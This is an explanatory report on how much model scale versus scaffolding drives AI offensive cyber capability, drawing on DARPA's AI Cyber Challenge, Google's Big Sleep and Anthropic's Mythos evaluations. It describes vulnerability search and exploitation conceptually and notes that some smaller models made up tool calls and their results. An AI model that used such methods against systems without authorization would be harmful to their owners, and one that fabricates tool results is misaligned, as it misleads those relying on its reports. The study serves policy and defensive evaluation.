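# How Large a Model Does Offensive Cyber Capability Require? Evidence from Automated Vulnerability Discovery

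## What do model scale and offensive cyber capability mean?

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find weaknesses in computer systems and use them to get in, take data or stop the systems working. For decades, this work required skilled people with specialised tools. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of it, and the people who build and test them disagree about where the ability comes from.

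Some security researchers credit the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, splits up the work, repeats attempts and checks results. Fort argues in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the lasting advantage lies in "the system, not the model". Niels Provos, a security engineer, takes a similar view in APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) after running one scaffold with several models, though he grants that model quality sets a floor.

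Yet the largest jumps in measured capability came with new frontier models, general-purpose large language models that were among the most capable at their release. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes "a substantial leap" with one such model from Anthropic, run in the same simple scaffold as its predecessors. It adds that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for hacking and that the skill came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes another "rapid advance" with new general models from OpenAI. Fort and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in their answers, since Fort's company, AISLE, runs its own flaw-finding system and Anthropic sells models.

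Both sides could be right, because people use "cyber capability" for several different tasks and "scale" for several different quantities. A claim that holds for one combination of task and quantity can be false for another.

### Software flaws and the older ways of finding them

A software flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake that lets someone make a program do what its makers never intended. Suppose a photo-sharing company's server reads uploaded pictures, and each file contains a caption preceded by a number giving the caption's length. The programmer set aside 100 bytes of memory for the caption, but the code copies as many bytes as the file declares. A 400-byte caption therefore overwrites 300 bytes of neighbouring memory, which is called a buffer overflow. The flaw is also a zero-day if someone else finds it before the software's maintainers know about it. Many kinds of flaws cause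 damage, and IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* traces the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks to software vulnerabilities.

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs to see which make it crash. A good fuzzer tracks which parts of the code each input reaches, keeps the inputs that reach somewhere new, and alters those further. It would probably find the caption flaw quickly. It does badly when a flaw needs a very particular input. If the crash happens only when a 32-bit field holds one exact value, a random guess has a one in 4.3 billion chance of triggering it. A fuzzer also tests only the code that someone has connected to it. Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, gives that as one reason fuzzing had missed a flaw in the database engine SQLite, since the standard set-up left out the extension containing the flaw. Some flaws never cause a crash. If a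 login page admits a user without the right password, the program keeps running normally, and as Carlini and colleagues point out, a fuzzer then has no forbidden action to detect.

Static analysis examines code without running it. An analyst writes a rule, such as "flag every copy whose length comes from an uploaded file", and a tool lists the matches. The tool may miss a check elsewhere in the program that makes a copy safe, so many of its warnings are false alarms that a person has to clear by hand.

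A language model can also interpret what code is meant to do. It can read function names, comments and documentation, compare the apparent purpose with the actual behaviour, and write an input to test whether a mismatch is a flaw. Older tools remain useful, and entrants combined language models with fuzzers and static analysis in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition for fully automatic systems that find and fix flaws ("cyber reasoning systems"). *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which models wrote scripts to generate starting inputs for fuzzers, while models and static-analysis tools together identified suspicious code. Among other things, the competition rewarded proofs of vulnerability, which are inputs that demonstrably trigger a flaw.

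### Four tasks

Recognition is the ability to spot a flaw in code that the model is shown. For example, if someone pastes in the thirty-line caption function and asks whether it is safe, the correct answer is that the function never checks the length.

Search is finding the flaw in a whole codebase. The photo server has 3,000 source files, and nobody has mentioned captions.

Exploitation means turning the flaw into a working attack. The attacker has to build a picture whose 300 surplus bytes overwrite the memory that determines what the processor runs next, so that uploading the picture gives the attacker control of the server. Modern systems are designed to make this hard. Many load a program at a different memory address each time it starts, and an attacker who cannot learn that address does not know where to point the processor.

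Intrusion is carrying out a multi-step attack on a network. From the photo server, the attacker reads a password left in a settings file, uses it to log in to the payroll machine, and moves on to the computer that manages every company account. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, describes automated campaigns of this kind as ones in which the agent chooses each action based on the current state of the attack. Testers usually measure intrusion on a cyber range, a simulated network built for such tests.

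Other writers divide the work differently. Fort separates scanning, detection, triage, patching and exploit construction, while Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* warns against conflating discovering flaws with exploiting them. They separate these tasks because a result on one is weak evidence about the next.

Finding a flaw in a whole codebase is harder than recognizing one in a selected function, partly because there is more code to examine and partly because of false alarms. Whoever picks out the right function for a model has already done most of the searching. Suppose a codebase has 10,000 functions and one is flawed. A model that always spots the flaw, but also flags 5 per cent of sound functions, produces about 500 false reports alongside the true one. It would still get a perfect score on a test that showed it only the flawed function. Fort, who isolated the relevant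 code before testing, says that his experiments did not test discovery across a whole codebase. Google Project Zero set a task between these two extremes when it gave its agent a recent code change and asked for related bugs, reasoning that a concrete starting point removes much of the ambiguity.

A search for vulnerabilities often ends with a crash, which is far from a working attack. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that showing a bug is reachable does not establish that anyone could do harm with it. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides exploitation into five tiers. On its target, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, an attacker must reach the faulty code, trigger the bug, gain some control over memory inside a walled-off region, escape that region, and finally run code of their choosing. Each tier takes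 different skills, and some bugs may never take an attacker through all five. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw in the video library FFmpeg that lets an attacker write a few bytes in the wrong place, but they doubt that anyone could easily build an attack on it.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that hacking puzzles test skills in isolation, whereas real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines. If an intrusion takes thirty steps and an agent completes each one 95 per cent of the time, with no second chances, the agent succeeds about 21 per cent of the time. Recovering from mistakes therefore matters as much as skill at any one step.

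Success on a range also does not imply skill at finding new flaws, because an intruder may need only a weak password or an unpatched server. An agent that fails on a range may still be able to exploit flaws. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) describes a masking effect in which an agent misidentifies the target's software early on and never gets a fair chance to attempt the exploit, but the whole attempt is recorded as an exploitation failure.

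### What a scaffold does

A language model by itself only takes in text and produces text. A scaffold opens files and runs programs for it.

An agent might search the photo server for flaws as follows. The scaffold puts the source code and a working copy of the server in a sealed environment, then prompts the model to rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain a flaw. The file that reads uploads gets a 5, so the scaffold opens a new session of the model on that file, with tools to read files, run commands and start a debugger. The model outputs a guess that the server doesn't check the caption's length, and a request to run the server on a picture with a 400-byte caption. The scaffold runs this test and returns the result. The server rejected the picture because its checksum, a number used to detect damaged files, was wrong.

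The model then writes a script that builds the same picture with a correct checksum. This time the server crashes, and AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it accesses memory it shouldn't, reports the line responsible. The model drafts a bug report. The scaffold replays the picture on a clean copy of the server, discards the report if it duplicates an earlier one, and asks another session of the model whether the bug is real and worth a maintainer's time. If the first session had found nothing, the scaffold would have moved on to the next file.

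The model supplied the ratings, the guess, the repaired test and the second opinion. Ordinary software did everything else, including the replay that makes the finding trustworthy.

Real scaffolds vary a great deal in how much they do. The one that Carlini and colleagues used rates files and double-checks reports much as above, but its main instruction is a paragraph that essentially tells the model to find a vulnerability. Provos built a more elaborate system, in which a coordinating model reads a running journal to decide which specialised agent to run next and never reads the target's code. Because the journal is stored on disk, each agent can start with an empty memory and read the journal to learn what has been done.

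It is hard to tell whether the model or the scaffold produced a result unless someone varies one and holds the other fixed. Lee and Brumley designed their benchmark to do that. They run every model in the same minimal scaffold, then again with coaching messages partway through, then again in the command-line tool supplied by the model's developer. They also limit attempts by turns, where a turn is one round of model thinking plus one tool call, so that a slow or expensive service does not count against a model. Even so, there may be no single way to divide credit between model and scaffold. In Include Security's *Web App Pentesting in the AI Era* (2026), a professional tester reports that results depend on how well the model, scaffold and task fit one another.

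### Four meanings of scale

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The total parameter count largely determines how much memory a computer needs to run the model. This memory requirement matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

Active parameters are those the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word). In a dense model, the active and total counts are the same. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the network, so the active count can be much smaller than the total. Fort's tables list DeepSeek R1 at 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active, and Qwen3 32B, a dense model, at 32 billion. R1 therefore has about 21 times as many total parameters as Qwen3 32B but only slightly more active ones. A headline about a "3.6-billion-parameter model" may refer to GPT-OSS-20b, which has 3.6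 billion active parameters but 20 billion in total.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 comes from counting. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. An invented model with 3 billion active parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs

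6 × (3 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

Making a model ten times larger and training it on a tenth of the data leaves the estimated training compute unchanged, so a small model may still have taken a lot of compute to train. The estimate excludes failed runs. It also excludes the compute that went into a stronger model whose outputs were used as training data, a practice called distillation. Later training, in which a model generates many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones, must be counted separately, so estimates for actual models have wide margins of error.

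Inference compute is what a trained model uses each time it runs, roughly 2 × N operations per token, ignoring the extra computation for long inputs. If the invented model processes 100 million tokens on a hard target, it uses about 6 × 10^17 FLOP, or about 1/450,000 of its training compute. Anyone with the model can therefore run it many times. Fort uses this to argue that cheap models can be run everywhere, while an expensive one has to be reserved for selected places. AISI expects scores on its ranges to keep rising as it allows more inference compute.

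How well repeated attempts can substitute for a better model depends on the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 1 per cent, 300 attempts give about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, but when p is zero, more attempts don't help. Repetition is also useful only if there is a way to identify the successful attempt, which is easy when it produces a crash and much harder when it produces only a claim about a flaw in a login page.

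Governments seeking to limit AI by scale have mostly focused on training compute. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute at which legal duties such as testing or reporting begin; the EU's AI Act contains one. A compute cap is an amount that developers may not exceed. If models trained with modest compute can carry out all four tasks in good scaffolds, a cap high enough to spare ordinary AI development would leave offensive capability available. If exploitation and intrusion require frontier general models, a cap could delay those capabilities as long as developers don't learn to achieve them with less compute.

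## What did the systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge run on?

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health research. It was the largest contest of cyber reasoning systems up to that time. The organisers recorded every team's spending, so outsiders can see what each finalist ran on. All seven used commercial general-purpose models, mostly from Anthropic and OpenAI, alongside extensive conventional fuzzing. One team also used a small open-weight model to help fix flaws rather than find them.

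### The final

Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final. The scored round took place in late June 2025, according to *ATLANTIS*, the winning team's technical report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), and DARPA announced the results that August. The systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on Microsoft's Azure cloud and $50,000 on calls to commercial language models.

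The scored part, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, had 48 projects based on 24 open-source codebases, the largest of which had 4.9 million lines. The organisers planted 63 flaws, 40 in C code and 23 in Java, and wrote most of them by hand so that no model could have memorised the answers in training. In 16 projects, a flaw could be anywhere in the codebase. The other 32 came with a recent code change, and the system had to find the flaws it had introduced. The changes with planted flaws were at most 1,407 lines long and contained 30 of the 63 flaws. Finding these 30 therefore required more than recognising a flaw in a given piece of code, but less than searching a whole codebase.

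Every scored project also came with harnesses, small programs that feed an input to a chosen part of the software. To prove a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the program crash, hang or run out of memory when fed through a harness. The final did not test whether systems could turn a crash into a working attack or break into a network. Scoring favored repair, with a patch earning up to 6 points and a proof of vulnerability up to 2. Correctly linking the findings about one flaw earned up to 7 more. Team Atlanta, the winner, got about a fifth of its points from proofs of vulnerability.

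According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent). The awards ceremony slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* by Andrew Carney, who managed the competition for DARPA, give the same counts but a total of 70, which lowers the rates to 77 and 61 per cent. According to an editor's note on DARPA's page, the administrator reviewed the total after the announcement and corrected it to 63. The page also describes the 68 per cent as a share of the flaws that teams identified, but it is a share of all 63; the teams patched about 80 per cent of the flaws they found. In the semifinal a year earlier, with much smaller budgets, they had found 22 of 59 flaws and patched 15.

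DARPA ran a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, before language models were available. In that contest, which ended in 2016, automatic systems found, exploited and patched flaws in each other's programs. They used fuzzing and symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and solves for values that would send the program down a chosen path. Automatic exploitation therefore does not always need a language model. But the programs were simplified and ran on an operating system built for the contest, whereas the AI Cyber Challenge used real software and dropped exploitation. Because both the targets and the tasks differed, comparing the two contests cannot show how much the models added.

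### Three designs

Team Atlanta's researchers came from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities. Their system, Atlantis, combined as many independent methods as possible. It started a separate manager for each project on dedicated machines, so that a failure on one project would not stop the others. The manager built the software in several versions, located the harnesses and divided the project's budget. Most of the budget for models went to two bug-finding modules, and a quarter went to patching.

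The bug-finding modules ran several fuzzers in parallel and shared useful inputs among them. Language models read the harness and the surrounding code, then wrote Python scripts to generate inputs in the right format. Other agents looked for suspicious code and tried to write crashing inputs for it directly. The manager replayed each crash in a copy of the organisers' environment. If the project was a code change, it also checked that the input did not crash the older version. It then discarded duplicates by comparing stack traces, the lists of functions that were active when the program crashed. Each new crash went to a group of eight patching agents, which stopped once one produced a patch that passed the tests.

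Carney's slides list o4-mini, GPT-4o and o3, all from OpenAI, as Atlantis's top three models, but Team Atlanta spent more on Anthropic's models ($20,000) than on OpenAI's ($6,600). The slides may rank models by number of calls, which would fit the spending if calls to OpenAI's models were more numerous but cheaper.

Trail of Bits, a New York security company, finished second with a system called Buttercup. Its engineers wanted to use language models only where older tools did badly. Trail of Bits' *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025) gives the rule as "Don't expect LLMs to do things they aren't good at!" According to the company's *Buttercup is now open-source!* (2025), the system builds the program with and without AddressSanitizer and similar tools, and starts standard fuzzers. Meanwhile, a language model writes programs that produce starting inputs, some meant to get the fuzzer going and others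 to reach functions it has not reached. The model also has a third, more expensive task, which is to explore the code for a flaw and try to prove it. Static-analysis tools index the code so that the models can look up a function or data type without reading whole files.

When inputs cause crashes, Buttercup removes the duplicates and passes each remaining crash to several patching agents with fixed roles. The agents revise the patch until it stops the crash and leaves the program's other functions working.

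Buttercup's top three models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1, and its engineers preferred GPT-4.1 for patching. Trail of Bits described these as "exclusively non-reasoning LLMs", meaning they did not work through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. According to Zhang and colleagues, the team believed mid-tier models would be enough if the scaffold divided the problem well. But these were still general models from leading developers, and Buttercup used them heavily. It read 12.8 billion tokens, about three times as many as Atlantis, according to Kim and colleagues.

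Theori, a US and South Korean security company, came third with RoboDuck, which relied mainly on language models and kept fuzzing as a backup. According to Theori (2025), RoboDuck first gathers many possible bugs. Infer, a static-analysis tool, supplies some, although about 99.9 per cent of its reports were false alarms under Theori's criteria. Language models supply others by reading the code, either one function at a time or in chunks of several files.

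A model then labels each report "likely" or "unlikely" to be real. RoboDuck uses the probabilities of the two labels to give the report a score between 0 and 1, at a cost of about $0.001. Only the top 20 per cent, or fewer if money is short, go to an agent that browses the code to check the claim, at about $0.50 a report. For 10,000 reports, scoring would cost $10 and checking the top 20 per cent would cost $1,000, compared with $5,000 to check them all.

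For each surviving report, RoboDuck runs three agents in parallel, one each on Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3. Each tries to write an input that crashes the program, with helper agents to answer questions about the code and run a debugger. When one succeeds, the other two stop. Patching starts at the same time as this search, because early submissions earned more points. Over the whole final, RoboDuck's top three models were o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. Tyler Nighswander, who led the team, said the system would still function without its non-AI parts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*.

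### Team Atlanta's small Llama

The only open-weight model in the final was Team Atlanta's fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has about 3 billion parameters. It chose which pieces of code to show a larger model before that model wrote a patch. Before the code was public, Trail of Bits guessed from interviews, in *AIxCC finals* (2025), that it was a 7-billion-parameter Llama specialised in analysing C.

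The idea came from a failure in the semifinal. Team Atlanta asked a patching agent 20 times to fix a flaw in the nginx web server without giving it the definitions of two data structures, and only 5 of the patches compiled. When the team included the definitions, 18 did. Including the whole codebase in every request would have been too expensive, so the team trained Llama to request the relevant parts.

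Llama receives a summary of the crash and lists functions or data types to look up. The scaffold fetches them, and Llama can then request more. In training, Llama had four rounds of requests, and then GPT-4.1 wrote a patch using the collected code. Llama's reward depended mainly on whether that patch compiled, removed the flaw and left the program working, and to a lesser extent on the format of Llama's requests.

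Training used a method called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem. Team Atlanta ran 12 attempts at a time and gave each an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one attempt leads to a good patch and earns 1 while the other 11 earn 0, the successful attempt gets an advantage of about 3.3 and the others get about −0.3. Training then makes the requests in the successful attempt more likely and those in the others slightly less likely, without anyone having to label the correct code to fetch.

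The training set had only seven flaws. Kim and colleagues report that later versions of the model led to fewer broken patches, but that it tended to forget what it had learned from earlier flaws as it trained on new ones. They add that late rule changes had cut into training time. This Llama shows that a small specialised model can be useful inside a larger system. It is not evidence that a small model can find flaws, because it started from a crash that another part of Atlantis had already produced.

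### Where the money went

The table combines Zhang and colleagues' spending figures with Kim and colleagues' counts of flaws found. Spending is in thousands of dollars.

| Team | Flaws found | Score | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | All models | Cloud compute | Score per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 392.8 | 6.6 | 20.0 | 2.8 | 29.4 | 73.9 | 3.80 |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | 219.4 | 0.6 | 20.6 | – | 21.1 | 18.5 | 5.54 |
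| Theori | 34 | 210.7 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 0.2 | 11.5 | 20.3 | 6.63 |
| All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain | 28 | 153.7 | 3.1 | 7.5 | 1.6 | 12.2 | 63.2 | 2.04 |
| Shellphish | 28 | 135.9 | 0.4 | 2.6 | – | 2.9 | 54.9 | 2.35 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | 105.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | – | 1.1 | 38.7 | 2.64 |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 9.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | <0.1 | 0.6 | 7.1 | 1.25 |

The numbers of flaws found probably include some real ones as well as planted ones, so they should not be read as shares of the 63. All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain (2025), for instance, counts six zero-days among its 28 flaws.

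The seven teams spent roughly $79,000 on models and $277,000 on cloud computers, which mostly ran fuzzers, builds and tests. Only Trail of Bits spent more on models than on computers. About 94 per cent of the model spending went to Anthropic and OpenAI, with more than two-thirds going to Anthropic alone.

Teams that spent more on models generally scored higher. The rankings by model spending and by score are the same except that Theori and All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain change places. Trail of Bits (2025) presented its own spending under the heading "LLMs are money well-spent". That may be right, but seven teams are a small sample, and some of the correlation could reflect which systems kept running, because a system that crashes stops both spending and scoring.

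The sixth-placed team, 42-b3yond-6ug, is an exception. This group from five universities found 41 flaws, two fewer than Team Atlanta, but spent only $1,100 on model calls, while Atlanta spent $29,400. Kim and colleagues counted about 171 million tokens for the group's models and 4.7 billion for Atlanta's.

*Two-year Recap*, a blog post by a core member of the team who writes as lkmidas, describes a system centred on fuzzing. The system ran the team's own optimised fuzzer for C at large scale, standard fuzzers for C and Java, and directed fuzzers that targeted recently changed functions. It also used a library of inputs that had triggered public vulnerabilities. It used language models for a few limited tasks, mainly writing scripts to generate starting inputs and writing patches. The team came sixth because it lost most of its patch points to a fault in its submission software. It ranked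 second on proofs of vulnerability alone.

### What the models added

Zhang and colleagues later tried to work out which flaws had been hard. Many of the researchers had competed, mostly for Team Atlanta, and others worked for the company that organised the contest. They had the full competition database and ran a plain fuzzer, with no language model, on the planted flaws. They ran it three times on each harness, for up to six hours each time, on 16 processor cores.

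The fuzzer triggered 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, for a total of 34 out of 63. This laboratory test was easier than the final because the researchers ran the fuzzer only on harnesses they knew led to a flaw. However, a longer run or better starting inputs might have triggered more flaws.

Every finalist except Lacrosse found between 7 and 16 flaws that the plain fuzzer had missed. Together they found 22 such flaws, 15 of them in the projects that came with a code change. Some of these flaws trigger only on compressed input. A fuzzer's random changes to a compressed file usually break the compression, so the program rejects the file. A language model can read the code, work out what the decompressed data should contain, and write a script that builds the data and compresses it. Models had more trouble with long chains of exact transformations. No team found a flaw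 in the network tool curl that required an input encrypted with AES and encoded in Base64, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up from step to step.

They credit language models with most of the advantage over plain fuzzing, arguing that models were the most common addition and that only a few teams made major improvements to the fuzzers themselves. Trail of Bits, Theori and All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain mostly combined basic fuzzing with models, and all three found flaws that fuzzing alone had missed. The argument is fairly persuasive for those teams but weaker for 42-b3yond-6ug, whose custom fuzzers and library of old inputs could also explain the extra flaws it found.

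The final scores are a poor guide to any of this, because stability explains most of the gap between teams. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, then largely stopped scoring after the third and fourth of the final's seven phases. The likely cause is a project based on Wireshark, a network traffic analyzer. Once built, the project took up about a terabyte of disk space, enough to crash a system that did not manage its storage carefully. Lacrosse's main scheduling machine ran out of memory and never recovered. Even Atlantis failed without warning on every project from one Java library. Theori also lost second place because of penalties for inaccurate submissions.

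Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system could have finished in the top three just by reliably combining plain fuzzing with a basic patching agent. That agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial general-purpose model. An attacker who only wanted to find flaws would not need the model, because its role would be to write patches.

Nobody has tested the finalists by removing or replacing one component at a time and measuring the change (an ablation study). Zhang and colleagues considered such a study too expensive because the seven systems are so large and so different from one another.

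### Did the teams need frontier models?

The seven expert teams were free to choose their tools, and all chose leading commercial models. This does not show that the task required them, because the rules made that choice very convenient. Each team had $50,000 of credit for commercial models in the final, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each given every team another $50,000 for development. Unspent money earned no points, so a cheaper model gave no scoring advantage. A team that wanted to run its own model had to rent the hardware with its cloud budget.

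Training a model was also risky. The semifinal rules did not allow custom models, but the final did, according to Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025). Two teams fine-tuned open models, and only Team Atlanta deployed one. Zhang and colleagues think that writing good prompts for commercial models made more sense, because training was costly and uncertain and the data for it was hard to get. They suggest that future competitions add a separate track for open models.

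Some evidence suggests that model quality mattered. Theori's *Building Effective LLM Agents* (2025) reports that smaller models had trouble using tools. Some made up both a tool call and its result, after which the agent was almost certain to fail. Theori reduced the problem by forcing the model to make a real tool call at every step, so a better scaffold partly compensated for the weakness. Kim and colleagues suggest that Atlantis may have benefited from using more powerful models than Buttercup, but that comparison is hard to trust because Buttercup largely stopped scoring partway through the final.

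Trail of Bits placed second without the most expensive reasoning models. But it used Claude Sonnet 4, a strong general model in mid-2025, so its result does not show that a small model would have been enough. Lacrosse relied mostly on cheaper models, including GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini, but it crashed early, so its result is almost useless for judging whether such models were enough.

42-b3yond-6ug found 41 flaws for $1,100, which is the best evidence against a need for heavy use of frontier models. But its top three models were GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, so it still used leading models, though sparingly. A cap on training compute would affect which models exist. It would matter less to a team that needs a model only for a few well-chosen tasks, if an older or smaller model could also do them. The final did not test this, which would require running the same system with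 different models. All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain later introduced a leaderboard of this kind, based on about 40 practice challenges.

### Zero-days in the final and afterwards

Because the organisers used real software, the systems could also find flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially reported 18 such flaws, 12 in Java code and 6 in C, and 11 patches. The maintainers of one project had independently found and fixed one of the 18. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 distinct zero-days, 12 of them patched, in 10 projects. Every team found at least one.

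These discoveries address one concern, that the planted flaws might have been unrealistically easy to find, but the discoveries are only crashes, not working attacks.

After the final, DARPA and ARPA-H offered the seven teams another $1.4 million to use their systems on important software, with up to $10,000 per project and $200,000 per team. By the end of this work in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the data store Redis, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They earned $830,000 of the $1.4 million. These results show that the approach works on real software, but not which models it needs, because the teams had modified their systems since the competition and the total is not broken down by model.

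Cybersecurity Dive describes these open-source systems as far cheaper than Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Both finalists it quotes, Theori and Trail of Bits, sell security services. "Open source" here refers to the scaffold. The free version of Buttercup runs on a laptop but requires paid access to a commercial model from at least one provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

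## What did Google's and Anthropic's bug-finding agents run on?

Google's and Anthropic's best-known bug-finding results came from general-purpose models. Google found its first zero-day with Gemini 1.5 Pro in a scaffold made for security research, and Anthropic found many with Claude Mythos Preview in a much simpler scaffold. Both companies have disclosed little more than the names of the models their agents ran on, and Google has sometimes named only the model family. They could say exactly what they used because they train their own models, unlike most finalists in DARPA's contest, which built scaffolds around models that other companies had trained.

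### Project Naptime

Google's Project Zero began work on Naptime, a scaffold for vulnerability research, in mid-2023. Glazunov and Brand (2024) tested it on CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests from Meta. Meta had concluded that language models were poor at finding and exploiting memory flaws, but Glazunov and Brand thought the design of the test partly explained the results. The model received a whole C++ source file and had to produce a single input that would break the program, without writing out any reasoning or trying an input to see what happened.

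Naptime gave the model four tools. A code browser displayed any function or variable and listed the places that referred to it. A Python interpreter let the model do arithmetic and build precise inputs. A debugger ran the program and showed its internal values at chosen points. A reporter let the model declare success or give up. If the model declared success, Naptime itself checked whether the program had crashed. Each attempt had up to 16 steps. Naptime made up to 20 separate attempts because models were inefficient at pursuing several theories within one attempt.

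Naptime raised the best score on Meta's buffer overflow tests from 0.05 to 1.00, and on Meta's "advanced memory corruption" tests from 0.24 to 0.76. Google's claim of a 20-fold gain comes from the buffer overflow result, which compares a single attempt without Naptime to ten or more with it. The table uses 20 attempts both with and without Naptime. Its memory corruption scores come from a corrected version of the tests, which Glazunov and Brand reran after finding that many of the programs had an unintended, easy way to crash.

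| Model | Buffer overflow, plain prompt | Buffer overflow, Naptime | Memory corruption, plain prompt | Memory corruption, Naptime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

On buffer overflows, the two stronger models scored nearly full marks with the same scaffold, while the two weaker ones scored about a quarter. Glazunov and Brand explain that smaller models had trouble chaining the steps each attempt required: requesting code, writing valid Python, running the program and reporting the result.

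Part of the gap came from the prompt, though, which never mentioned that the task involved exploiting a flaw. Adding one sentence saying so raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 0.26 to 0.72. More attempts also helped. With 40 attempts at the original memory corruption tests, Flash scored 0.67 and Pro 0.68. However, the tests used small artificial programs that always contained a flaw, and Glazunov and Brand point out that much of real security research is finding where to look.

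### The first SQLite flaw

Google DeepMind joined the project, which became Big Sleep, and in 2024 the team tried the agent on SQLite. Google Project Zero chose SQLite because Team Atlanta had found a flaw in it during DARPA's contest, and the researchers wanted to see if they could find a more serious one.

Google's researchers collected recent changes to SQLite's code and removed the trivial ones by hand. They gave the agent each remaining change, with the developers' description of it, as a starting point. Attackers often work this way, starting from an already fixed flaw and looking for a similar one nearby.

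The successful run used Gemini 1.5 Pro. It started from a change to how SQLite plans searches of virtual tables, which behave like ordinary tables but get their contents from code. The agent first suspected that SQLite mishandled the conditions in such searches. It read the related functions, adapted a test that came with the change, and ran the test in the debugger. The test failed because it needed an extension that this copy of SQLite lacked. The agent then looked through the code for a built-in virtual table and wrote a new query for it that crashed the program.

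The crash revealed a slightly different bug from the one the agent was looking for. SQLite sometimes uses −1 as a special column number, and one function did not handle it. In the test build, an internal check caught the value and stopped the program. Release builds omit that check, so in those the function would have written outside its buffer, which the researchers considered likely to be exploitable. The agent's description of the problem was vague before the crash but accurate afterwards. SQLite's developers fixed the bug on the day they received the report, before any official release included it.

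The agent searched with a strong hint, and it stopped after causing a crash, without building an attack. It also relied on knowledge from the model's general training. In some runs it immediately used the right built-in table without looking it up, and the researchers remarked that its knowledge of SQLite seemed far greater than their own.

The researchers then checked whether fuzzing could have found the same flaw. They ran AFL, a popular fuzzer, on the same program they had given the agent, after confirming that AFL's starting inputs contained the necessary keywords. AFL had not found the flaw after 150 CPU-hours. Further tests suggested that it would find the flaw quickly only if it began with an input very close to the crashing query.

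But 150 CPU-hours is only about nine hours on a 16-core machine. AFL is also badly suited to database queries, because most of its random changes produce text that the database rejects. The team acknowledged this and said a fuzzer designed for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. It did not report how many agent runs came before the successful one, so nobody can compare how much computing the two methods needed. It also did not report trying a smaller model on the same task, so the result shows that Gemini 1.5 Pro was sufficient but not that the task needed a model of that class.

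### Big Sleep since 2024

Big Sleep's most publicised find came in July 2025. *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025) announced that the agent had discovered an SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965, that only attackers knew about and might soon use. Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly stopped an attempt to exploit a flaw in the wild.

Human analysts had already done part of the work. A Google spokesperson told The Record (*Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*) that the company's threat intelligence group had found signs of attackers preparing a zero-day but could not identify the flaw. The group passed its clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate the flaw. Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, adds that a person doing the agent's job would have had to compare two versions of the source code. The flaw's entry in MITRE's public catalogue,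 *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), credits a Google analyst "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". Google rated the flaw 7.2 out of 10 in that entry, or "high", although its announcement called it critical.

SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reports that Google refused to give technical details and that it was unclear what information the agent had received. That matters because, if the information pointed to a few functions, the agent's task was closer to recognizing a bug than to searching for one.

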